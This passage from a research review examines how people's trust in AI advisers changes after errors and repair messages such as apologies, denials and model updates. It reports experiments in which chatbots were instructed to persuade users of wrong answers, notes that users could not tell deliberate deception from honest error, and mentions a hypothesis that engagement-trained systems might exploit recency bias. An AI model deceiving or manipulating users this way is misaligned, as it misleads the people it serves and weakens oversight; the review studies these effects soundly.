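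Stated opinions did change somewhat. In Experiment 2, students who got no feedback rated how often the assistant had been wrong at 3.0 out of 7 when it had always been right and 4.0 when it had always been wrong. So they had some sense of its accuracy, although this did not show in their final decisions.

Earlier work had suggested that people can learn which advisers are more accurate without feedback. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes held more dots, with advice from four simulated advisers. The half who got no feedback still favoured the more accurate advisers. The proposed explanation is that people use their own confidence in place of feedback. If they are sure of an answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, and if they are unsure, they learn little from the disagreement.

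Agreement is a weak signal, however. With two possible answers and independent errors, a person who is right with probability *a* and an adviser who is right with probability *b* will agree at this rate:

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. A 30-point gap in accuracy becomes a 12-point gap in agreement. Someone who is right only half the time will agree with any adviser on 50% of questions, so they can't use agreement to judge how accurate an adviser is.

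Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions in their experiments so that each participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two, and the assistant agreed with them twice however accurate it was. This controls for agreement but removes a signal that people ordinarily have, because an assistant that was always wrong would soon contradict something its user knew well. Participants learned little from the assistant's arguments alone, but the results probably overstate how long such an assistant could go undetected in everyday use.

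Agreement is also misleading when the person and the adviser make the same mistakes. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to be confident about, and a model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. With no feedback, people relied more on the model in the next 10 cases if it had agreed with them more. In a second experiment, people learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases, and their reliance then depended mostly on that single figure rather than on agreement. Without it, users with a mistaken belief may trust an assistant that shares the belief more than one that could correct it.

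### Human advisers, and telling mistakes from deception

Experiment 4 compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from other participants. The 263 people who received advice were US adults recruited online, and all got feedback. Their adviser had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations. In the fifth, people adopted GPT-5's answer 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% of the time after a mixed one. They adopted a human adviser's answer 51% and 45% of the time, respectively, and that difference was not significant.

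This does not show that people generally trust other people less, because the researchers assigned the human advisers an answer to defend, often one they did not believe, and many defended it badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Their poor explanations may have offset any trust they would have gained by being right.

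People also followed GPT-5 readily before it had any record. In the first conversation, they adopted its answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. The evidence on whether people gain trust is mixed. In the planned comparison, the rise from 83% to 90% after a perfect record was not significant, but the assistant had been right more often in the first conversations than in the last. An exploratory comparison that matched the assistant's accuracy more closely found a significant rise, from 74% to 90%.

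Feedback can show that an answer was wrong without showing why. After Experiment 1, students rated how likely it was that the assistant had made errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the assistant that was always wrong, the averages were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. For the one that was right half the time, both were 4.9. More errors made students suspect both explanations more, but they rated the two about equally, even though the assistant was in fact following instructions to mislead them.

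Students had little evidence for telling honest errors from deliberate ones, since both can produce the same message. The consent form had also mentioned deception, so they may have been more suspicious than ordinary users. The confusion still matters for oversight, because checking facts is the right response to an assistant that gets them wrong, but an assistant that is working against its user may need to be stopped.

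The experiments differ from ordinary use in other ways. Conversations in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and nobody earned more for answering correctly. A model instructed to persuade may defend an error more skilfully than one that has made a mistake. Only Experiments 1 to 3 included an assistant that was always wrong, and their participants were all students at one university. The comparison of results with and without feedback used only GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

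### Writing tasks with no marked answers

Much of what people ask assistants to do has no answer key. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) followed 302 people as they wrote an argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. Participants had 30 minutes and could use the assistant however they liked. Before each new prompt, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to help them with the task.

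| Course of trust | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Stable throughout | 76.5% |
| Ended at least 2 points higher | 15.6% |
| Fell at least 2 points, then returned to near the starting level | 5.3% |
| Rose at least 2 points, then returned to near the starting level | 1.7% |
| Ended at least 2 points lower | 1.0% |

On average, trust rose by 0.111 points per turn. At that rate it would take nine turns to gain one point, and the average participant took fewer than five. The top of the scale probably kept some increases in trust from being recorded, since people with stable trust started at 5.96 on average, and anyone who starts at 6 or 7 cannot rise by 2 points. The screen also showed people their previous rating, which may have encouraged them to repeat it.

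It is unclear why trust rose. Park and colleagues suggest that people judged the assistant by how fluent and coherent its text was, so they counted each well-written reply as another success. This is plausible, but the study did not vary fluency. Alternatively, the assistant may have been good at helping with essays, which would have justified higher trust. The rating also covered support with the task, and a person can reasonably be happy with that support without believing every fact in the text.

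People may have distinguished between kinds of help. Trust was lowest, at 5.76, in turns where they asked for information, and higher where they asked for edits or a review of their draft. Perhaps people worry more about invented facts than about bad prose, although those who trusted the assistant less may also have preferred to ask it for information.

Style may also have mattered in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 opened by complimenting the participant, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for several features of the participant's first message. The researchers did not assign compliments at random, so this is only a correlation.

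The essay writers' confidence that they could complete the essay alone also fell, by 0.115 points per turn. If that happens in other tasks, users could lose faith in their own judgement when it is their only way to check the assistant. The study doesn't show whether the writers missed more errors as a result, because it included no planted errors and no count of the assistant's own.

### When feedback is absent, late or hard to interpret

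In laboratory studies, users usually get either immediate, clear feedback or none. Outside the laboratory, feedback can fall short in several ways, and each creates a different difficulty for users learning how much to trust an assistant.

Acting on a model's advice can prevent users from learning whether the advice was right. Lu and Yin give the example of college admissions. An admissions office that uses a model can see how the students it admits perform, but never how the rejected applicants would have done. Even after years of use, the office may therefore learn only about applicants the model rated too highly, because it can't directly discover which ones were rated too low.

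When feedback is delayed, people keep relying on the assistant before they learn whether its earlier advice was right. Lu and Yin also give the example of long-term investment. Someone who asks for advice every month and judges each decision after five years will make 60 decisions before seeing the first result. By then the assistant may be running on a different model.

Sometimes users learn the outcome but cannot tell how the assistant's work affected it. Suppose an assistant drafts a cover letter and the employer rejects the applicant. The letter may have been poor, or another candidate may have been stronger. An offer is just as ambiguous, since a good CV can make up for a bad letter. The applicant may blame the assistant for a rejection it did not cause, or credit it with an offer that came despite the letter.

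Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem in a naval battle game. Twenty-six people divided five aircraft between attack and defence over up to seven one-minute steps. One AI adviser recommended how many to send on attack, and another how many to keep for defence. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often failed to identify which decisions had caused the loss and tended to blame one of the advisers, so their changes had little to do with what had gone wrong.

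The sample was small, and no group received clear feedback on each decision, so the study can't show how much such feedback would have helped. Delay was only part of the difficulty, because the screen showed running scores during the game without linking them to particular decisions. The scores also didn't reliably reflect the advisers' quality, since the researchers had paired the badly trained advisers with the easiest games.

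## How the timing, severity and confidence of errors matter

People who discover that an algorithm makes mistakes may stop using it even when it is more accurate than they are. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this tendency and tested it in five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how past MBA students had ranked in their class, as a percentile. A statistical model made predictions for the same students. One group first saw how 15 of their own forecasts turned out, another saw how 15 of the model's did, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for 10 more students.

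People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's and the human forecasts, and for 83% of them the model did better in the practice rounds. Even that 83% were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

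Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The model missed by about 23 percentiles on average and came within 5 percentiles of the truth for fewer than two students in ten. People who had not seen its forecasts knew only that it was sophisticated and that "thoughtful analysts" had built it. Those who lost confidence after seeing its forecasts were wrong to turn to a human forecaster who did even worse.

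Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. But in most of the studies, the human forecaster was the participant. In the one study where people chose between the model and a stranger, those who had seen the model perform rated their confidence in it 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale than those who had seen neither forecaster. The corresponding difference for the stranger was 0.32 points. The gap is fairly small, although the stranger made larger errors. People may be more lenient towards themselves than towards other people.

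Later work narrowed the finding. The original participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In the same researchers' follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can nearly always adjust the answers they get. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) contrast algorithm aversion with the "algorithm appreciation" that Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019, when people chose between advice from algorithms and from other people on tasks such as estimating someone's weight. The two findings are compatible, since people in the first MBA study who had seen no forecasts also had more confidence in the model (3.04 out of 5) than in themselves (2.70). Seeing errors does not always make people give up on an assistant either. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, most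 of the students followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times.

### Early and late errors

Participants in the MBA studies saw errors throughout the practice rounds, so the results can't show whether the timing of an error matters. The two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* (2023) compared a substantial error soon after people started using a predictive algorithm with one after extended use. The early error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while the late one caused a smaller, temporary drop. When people had more control over how to use the predictions, timing no longer had a significant effect. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which despite its title summarises research on error timing, reports that people who could adjust how much they depended on an AI were more satisfied and more willing to rely on it.

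Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Stated trust fell significantly after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. Both research teams found that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones, but they disagree about how long the reduction lasts. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a run of good performance makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

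An attempt to teach people about an AI system's limits may have had a similar effect. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), a study with 234 participants, tested whether critically examining a system's performance in a debugging exercise would help people rely on it more appropriately. Participants relied on it less instead. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the exercise showed people the system's weaknesses too early.

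Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, seem to have found the opposite. Their 364 participants acted as military operators looking for threats or as moderators protecting teenagers on social media. Each person saw 14 images with a simulated classifier's label, said whether they agreed, and then learned the correct label. The classifier made one severe error, one minor error or none, and trust was measured by a questionnaire after the last image. These are the average scores out of 5:

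| Severity of error | Error on first image | Error at random position | Error on last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image. Freel and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events extra weight. However, trust was only 0.26 points lower after a severe error on the last image than after one on the first, and this is not among the significant pairwise differences they report. The evidence that a late severe error is worse than no error is much stronger than the evidence that it is worse than an early one.

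### Why the timing studies disagree

Much of the conflict may come from when researchers measured trust. People who saw an error on the last image filled in the questionnaire right afterwards, while those who saw one on the first image then saw 13 correct labels before answering.

Guo and Yang's tally of successes and failures shows how much this could matter. Take the user from the earlier example, who starts with α = 8 and β = 2, adds 1 to α for each success and adds 3 to β for each failure. The assistant handles 14 cases and gets one wrong:

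| Expected trust | Error on case 1 | Error on case 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Just after the error | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| After all 14 cases | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The early error lowers trust more at first, by 0.18 compared with 0.11 for the later one, because it is a larger share of what the user has seen so far. But final trust is the same whether the error comes early or late. A researcher who measured trust after every case would conclude that early errors reduce trust more, while one who measured it only at the end would find no difference.

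A late error can leave trust lower at the end than an early one only if older events count for less. If the user shrinks both totals by 10% before adding each new result, trust ends at 0.88 after the early error and 0.71 after the late one, which matches the direction of the image-classification results. But the late error also causes the larger immediate fall (0.24 compared with 0.20), whereas late errors did less damage in the legal task. The numbers are invented, but they show that a simple recency bias can't easily explain both experiments.

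The studies also measured different things. The image study measured stated trust, while the findings that early errors are worse mainly concern reliance. An experiment described by the Berlin University Alliance measured both. People rated a simulated assistant as significantly more trustworthy when its error came early rather than late, but the weight they gave its advice did not differ significantly. This fits the idea that late errors affect answers to final questionnaires more than behaviour, although the researchers suspect that many participants did not notice the errors.

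User control is a less convincing explanation. Participants in the legal task judged each case themselves before seeing the advice and could then decide how much of it to accept, so they apparently had considerable control. Yet their reliance fell significantly only after early errors. Severity may explain more, since minor errors in the image study made almost no difference whenever they occurred.

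Differences in how researchers measure trust can't explain all the conflicting findings on error timing. According to Freel and colleagues, a study of companion robots by Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors at the beginning of an interaction reduced trust more than severe errors at the end. Another robot study found the reverse.

For someone supervising an assistant, the results on reliance are more worrying than the low scores after a late error. After a long good run, an error changed people's behaviour only briefly or not detectably. That is sensible if the error was a rare accident, but dangerous if it is the first sign of a change, such as an update to the model or the user's move to harder tasks. Across the studies in *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, and the thesis warns that the resulting recovery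 of trust may not always be appropriate.

A company could also exploit recency bias by ending sessions with an assistant's most reliable answers. Freel and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise engagement might learn to do this without anyone intending it, a hypothesis they did not test.

### Severe and minor errors

The image study suggests that severe errors reduce trust more than minor ones, whereas the tally model counts every failure equally. Average trust was 3.03 in the severe-error groups and 3.27 in the minor-error groups. These averages include people who were assigned to a severity level but saw no error. Without them, the averages are about 2.92 and 3.27, so the effect of severity was probably larger than the published comparison suggests. Trust after a minor error was almost the same as in the corresponding group that saw no error.

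These differences are modest. The two groups that saw no errors differed by 0.14 points, which gives a rough idea of how much could be due to chance. When these groups were excluded, the overall effects of severity and timing were still significant, but only just, and the evidence that the two interact was weaker (p = 0.08).

The results for the two roles are harder to interpret. Military operators who saw a severe error on the last image scored 0.85 points lower than those assigned to the severe condition who saw no error. Among social media moderators, the difference was 0.55 points and not significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving when the stakes are high. But 0.55 points on a five-point scale is not negligible, each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and the researchers applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Their overall analysis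 also found no significant difference between the roles in the effects of severity and timing. Moderators may well have reacted to severe errors too, without the study being large enough to detect it.

Participants' written comments are better evidence that the role mattered. Military operators mentioned distrust and serious consequences more often, and one participant wrote that the mistake "could have ended lives". Moderators who saw a severe error on the first image often described a bad first impression that improved as the classifier got the rest right. Some military operators stayed wary after an early error, however well the classifier did later.

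Participants had help judging severity. In one published example, the feedback described an error as "a very minor misclassification". Ordinary users have to judge severity themselves, and may learn only later that a small-looking mistake in a spreadsheet led to a bad purchase. The experiment also covered only false alarms, in which the classifier labelled something harmless as dangerous. It did not cover missed dangers, which are often more important for a person supervising an agent.

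Freel and colleagues cite earlier work by Parasuraman in which participants kept using an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. A severe error may therefore lower people's trust ratings more than it changes how much they rely on a machine.

### Confident errors

Some AI systems show a confidence score, such as 80%, with each answer. If answers with high scores are usually correct, users can check only the answers with low scores. A wrong answer with a high score does extra damage because it also makes the score less useful.

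Dhuliawala and colleagues studied this with their betting game, in which people judged a simulated AI system's answers and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. Under normal conditions, the system was right 70% of the time. Its correct answers had confidence scores between 45% and 85%, and its wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so every answer above 55% was correct and every answer below 45% was wrong. The researchers call these answers calibrated, but a strictly calibrated system would be right 80% of the time when it gave a score of 80%, whereas this one was always right at that score. Participants could therefore do well by learning a simple cut-off.

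The control group saw 60 such answers. Another group saw 10, then five wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more normal ones. After the confident errors, this group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They also judged the system's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group. In an analysis of how each person's bets changed, the drop was 1.4 cents.

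Once the system was behaving normally again, the group that had seen five confident errors gained 4.0 cents per answer, while the control group gained 5.2. The difference adds up to about 54 cents over the last 45 answers, not counting any money lost on the errors themselves.

In a further experiment, they varied the number of confident errors from one to nine:

| Confident errors | Change in bets | Average bet after answer 40 | Correct judgements up to answer 40 | Correct judgements after answer 40 | Gain per answer |
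|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

One confident error had no significant effect on bets. The drop in bets was largest after five confident errors, and further errors did not make people bet less. Earnings kept falling, mainly because people who had seen more confident errors became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their judgement then partly recovered. After answer 40, people who had seen five confident errors judged 90% of answers correctly, almost as many as the control group, but still bet 1.5 cents less than that group.

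It is uncertain how much of this effect came from the high confidence scores, because the group also saw five wrong answers in a row, while the control group would typically have seen one or two errors in five answers. The experiment had no group that saw five wrong answers in a row with low scores, so it could not separate the effect of confidence from the effect of repeated errors.

A third group saw five correct answers with confidence scores between 10% and 40%. They bet significantly less than the control group, although correct answers should have raised their bets if they cared only about whether answers were right. The mismatch between confidence and correctness therefore seems to matter in itself, though the effect on bets was milder than after confident errors. Underconfidence can lead people to reject good answers, and here it reduced earnings nearly as much as confident errors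 did, to 4.2 cents per answer compared with 4.0.

Distrust also spread between topics, but only partly. When the system made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. An assistant's confident mistake about history could therefore make someone slightly more suspicious of its arithmetic, even if its arithmetic is reliable.

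Misleading confidence scores do not always do lasting damage. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. They even learned to use one whose scores were reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. The difference is probably due to consistency. A user who knows that an assistant always overstates its confidence can mentally lower its scores, but a user who sees five misleading scores among 55 normal ones can't easily predict when the next will come.

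### Evidence from language models

Most of the aids in these experiments were simulations or simple predictive models that gave a label, a number or a short answer. Chatbots usually express confidence in words rather than percentages, and they can defend a mistake when a user questions it. Recent studies of generative AI cover related questions but do not directly repeat the experiments on timing or confidence.

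In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with generative AI, and deliberately introduced errors into its output. They varied the error rate (10%, 30% or 50%) and the difficulty of the task, because AI systems can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. This design tests whether people react differently to errors on easy tasks, which the older experiments mostly ignored, but not whether the same error does more harm early or late.

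Participants in the betting game always learned whether an answer was right. The experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used real language models, suggest that confident errors would lower trust much less without this feedback. A confident tone may also make users less likely to check answers.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how their trust had changed after hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. About half (49%) said it had not changed, 20% reported a slight drop and 31% a significant loss. Many said their trust depended on what was at stake, and one said they would never rely on ChatGPT for important, complex questions in an unfamiliar field. Because these are people's own recollections, they can't show how much any single error reduced trust. Some of those who reported a significant loss had known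 about hallucinations for a while and described a gradual decline. Others had not heard of them and probably lost trust when they saw the survey's example.

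## How trust recovers after a visible mistake

After a visible mistake, trust can recover because the assistant starts getting things right again, or because of an attempt to restore it, such as an apology, an explanation or a model update. Researchers call these attempts trust repair. Renewed accuracy gives the user new evidence about the assistant, but a repair message may not.

The experiments on timing included no apologies. Trust in the legal adviser still returned soon, but in the betting game, people who had seen confidently wrong answers were still betting less after more than 25 further questions. To find out what an apology or other message adds, researchers have to keep accuracy the same for everyone and vary only the message.

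### Five groups with the same accuracy

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, did this with 300 people. Half of them identified shapes and the other half animals. For each picture, a simulated AI proposed a label and the participant said whether it was right. The AI labelled 80% of the first 10 pictures correctly, 20% of the next 10, and 80% of the last 10. (The paper also describes only one mistake in each of the good phases, which would make the figure 90%.)

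Participants got no feedback, but half of the pictures showed familiar things such as rectangles or cats, so people could spot the AI's mistakes on those themselves. The rest showed obscure animals such as the markhor, or shapes the researchers had invented, with names like "Scleratice". People judged the AI's labels correctly for 99.7% of familiar shapes and 90.4% of familiar animals. For unfamiliar pictures, they were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

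Before the last phase, participants saw one of four messages or none, with 30 people per group for each task. Every message acknowledged that trust had fallen and ended with the hope that the person could trust the AI again. The apology expressed regret, the denial rejected blame, the promise committed the AI to doing better, and the model update announced a technical upgrade. A six-second wait followed the update message to make it more believable.

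Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire after each phase. During the bad phase, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 out of 7 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. In the group that saw no message, trust recovered only partly when accuracy improved. The table compares the other groups' final trust with this group's, after adjusting for earlier trust. Its figures are derived from the differences that Pareek and colleagues published.

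| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The model update raised trust above its first-phase level, although the AI was no more accurate than in that phase. After a denial, trust stayed close to its level in the bad phase.

The evidence is strongest for the model update, which did significantly better than no message, a promise or a denial in both tasks. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but the paper reports no significant difference between an apology and no message. An advantage of about 0.3 points would be easy to miss with groups of 30, so apologies may well help a little. Pareek and colleagues compared the messages only on the questionnaire. They recorded whether people agreed with each label, but did not test whether those who saw the update message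 agreed more often afterwards.

### Why an update message beat a promise

The promise and the update message both told people to expect better performance, and performance improved by the same amount after each. Some participants doubted that a machine could make a sincere promise, and one had assumed that the AI was already doing its best. The update message attributed the errors to a faulty model and gave people reason to think that someone had fixed the problem. One participant said the message made them less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose.

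Recovery may also be partial because earlier failures still count, as they do in Guo and Yang's tally of successes and failures. If a user starts with α = 8 and β = 2 and adds 1 to the relevant total after each result, so that successes and failures count equally, expected trust is 0.80 after the first phase, 0.60 after the second and 0.65 after the third. An unbiased learner would therefore regain only some of the lost trust, since the bad phase is still a third of the evidence. But if the user believes that the update replaced the faulty model, the old results no longer apply, and a tally restarted at 8 and 2 would bring trust to 0.80 after the same final phase.

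These numbers are invented and apply only if the user can recognise every error. They could explain why people who believed in an update returned to their earlier level of trust, but not why their trust rose above it. Emotion may also slow recovery when there is no message. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of online health consultations, argues that rebuilding trust is harder than building it the first time, because people must also overcome negative feelings and the fear of further harm.

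### Judging unfamiliar work by familiar work

Participants could not directly check the AI's labels for invented shapes or obscure animals, so they judged them by how well it labelled familiar pictures. They were more likely to accept an unfamiliar label if the AI had just labelled a familiar picture correctly. Pareek and colleagues give odds ratios of 1.62 for shapes and 1.56 for animals. An odds ratio of 1.62 means that someone who would accept half of the unfamiliar labels after a visible mistake would accept about 62% after a visible success. The paper's regression coefficients imply ratios of about 1.60 for shapes and 1.78 for animals, so the published figure for animals may be too low.

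It is less certain that people reacted to the most recent picture in particular. Most visible mistakes came in the bad phase, and the analysis did not adjust for phase, so people may have been responding to a whole run of errors. Several participants wrote, however, that they judged each unfamiliar picture by the familiar one before it.

Using an AI's performance on easy tasks to judge its work on hard ones is reliable if it is about equally good at both. If it is not, visible improvement on easy tasks could restore trust in hard work that is as bad as before. For example, an accountant might notice that an assistant has stopped making mistakes in simple sums and start accepting its advice on foreign tax law again. Correct sums are weak evidence that the tax advice is right, but they may be the only part the accountant can check.

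### Why repair messages wear out

Pareek and colleagues tested one message after one bad phase, but in ordinary use an assistant may apologise for a mistake and then make another. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan ran an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's summary of the work, *Robot* (2023), none of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, suggest that trust may not have had enough time to recover between mistakes.

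Users have good reason to give repair messages less weight over time. A promise to do better is a prediction, and the next error is evidence against it. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant's problem is fixed, and expects it to be wrong 5% of the time if so and 30% of the time if not. One more error is six times as likely if the problem remains, so the chance that it is fixed falls to about 14%. A second error lowers it to about 3%, which leaves the user little reason to believe the same promise again. Correct answers between the errors would raise these figures a little.

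The review *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises do less to restore a robot's perceived ability and integrity as errors accumulate. It also describes evidence that a robot loses more trust by breaking a promise than by failing again after a simpler attempt to repair trust. *Promises and Lies* (2006) found a similar limit in trust between people. A consistent run of trustworthy actions could restore trust after untrustworthy behaviour, but if deception had accompanied that behaviour, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and the same run of good actions.

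*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) suggests that repeated attempts to repair trust don't always fail. In the experiment, 400 people worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked 10 boxes, and the participant checked each serial number and approved or rejected the box. In four of the five groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. Depending on the group, it then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. The fifth group saw no errors. Participants answered three questions about trust before and after each mistake.

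Apologies worked better for people who thought the robot could have feelings. For each extra point on a scale of perceived feeling, the change in trust after an error and apology was 0.44 points more favourable, compared with 0.15 points when the robot gave no message, which was not significantly different from zero. Denials also seemed to work better for these people, but the effect of perceived feeling did not differ significantly from its effect when there was no message. The researchers found no clear evidence that any message became less effective from one error to the next. They conclude that apologies and denials can keep working on people who see the robot as able to feel.

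The two experiments may be compatible, because a message can soften each drop in trust without fully restoring it. Either way, the average benefit seems small. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants. Every study included a comparison group with which the robot made no attempt to repair trust. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect so small that it is "not practically meaningful". These averages across robots and tasks do not rule out a larger effect from a message that reports a specific fix, as the model update did.

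### Messages compared with success

A small experiment allows a rough comparison between repair messages and renewed success. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, analysed data from 16 people who each managed 60 simulated hospital deliveries. For each delivery, the participant either sent a robot on its own or steered it by remote control. Robots sent on their own succeeded 75% of the time and gave some explanation, apology or denial whenever they failed. The researchers' model treats trust as either high or low, infers it from people's choices and estimates how it changes after each event:

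| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

One success was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message, the long explanation, which described the cause of the failure and a remedy, such as a member of staff cleaning a dirty camera lens. The percentages are rough because the experiment had only 16 participants. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any of the messages was better than silence.

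Denial preserved high trust best here, but it did worst in the study by Pareek and colleagues. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) also found that denials, promises and justifications of the mistake all helped a robot regain trust. One possible explanation is that denials, even false ones, work best when people can't check them. Someone who has just seen an AI call a rectangle a triangle knows that it made a mistake, but the hospital participants had no way to find out whether someone had really given the robot the wrong room details.

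### Repair after a language model's mistake

Findings about robots and image classifiers may not apply to chatbots, which can produce a fluent apology for any error. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) report a study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, of how trust recovers after a language model makes an error. They showed 68 people a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, participants rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall. Depending on their group, they also saw confidence scores, read explanations of what the system could do, or could give feedback and exercise some control.

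Trust dropped immediately after the error and recovered much more slowly than reliability ratings did. This may be reasonable, because the reliability ratings concerned one answer at a time, while trust concerned the AI model as a whole. Trust recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. The tally model predicts a similar slowdown.

The three strategies did not differ in how well trust recovered. Every participant got one of them, so they may all have helped equally or not at all. Martell and colleagues suggest that early errors may do permanent damage, and some participants described lasting distrust. But 17 more questions in one sitting are too few to show that the damage is permanent.

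People have preferences about how a chatbot apologises. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between pairs of apologies in three imagined conversations. In one, the chatbot got a reservation time wrong. In another, it invented a research paper, and in the third, it suggested nursing or teaching to a woman interested in problem solving. A rote apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and a correction. An explanatory apology added a cause, such as a missed time-zone difference, and an empathic one acknowledged the effect on the user.

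Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall and for the wrong reservation time. For the biased career advice, they preferred empathic ones, partly because some thought that blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. For the invented paper, no preference was statistically clear after correction for multiple comparisons. Rote apologies were the least preferred overall, and the people who chose them usually did so because they were brief.

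The study can't show which apology restores the most trust, because it measured preferences and had no version without an apology. Also, the user in the story had already noticed the mistake, and every apology came with a successful correction. In separate ratings, participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented paper or the biased advice. The type of error may therefore matter as much as the wording of the apology.

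Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, measured trust before and after an attempt to repair it. In their second experiment, 294 South Koreans who had invested in funds went through three rounds of simulated financial advice. Some got bad advice in the second round and then saw that their fund had lost money. Some participants then read an explanation of the cause of the error, the system's limits and how to interpret later recommendations.

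The error substantially affected trust (η² = 0.141, accounting for roughly 14% of the variation). Explanations significantly improved recovery, and some evidence suggested that trust ended up higher than it started. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation. Of the three studies, this is the best test of whether an explanation helps, because it included a comparison group without one. However, it measured what people said they would do next, not whether they followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

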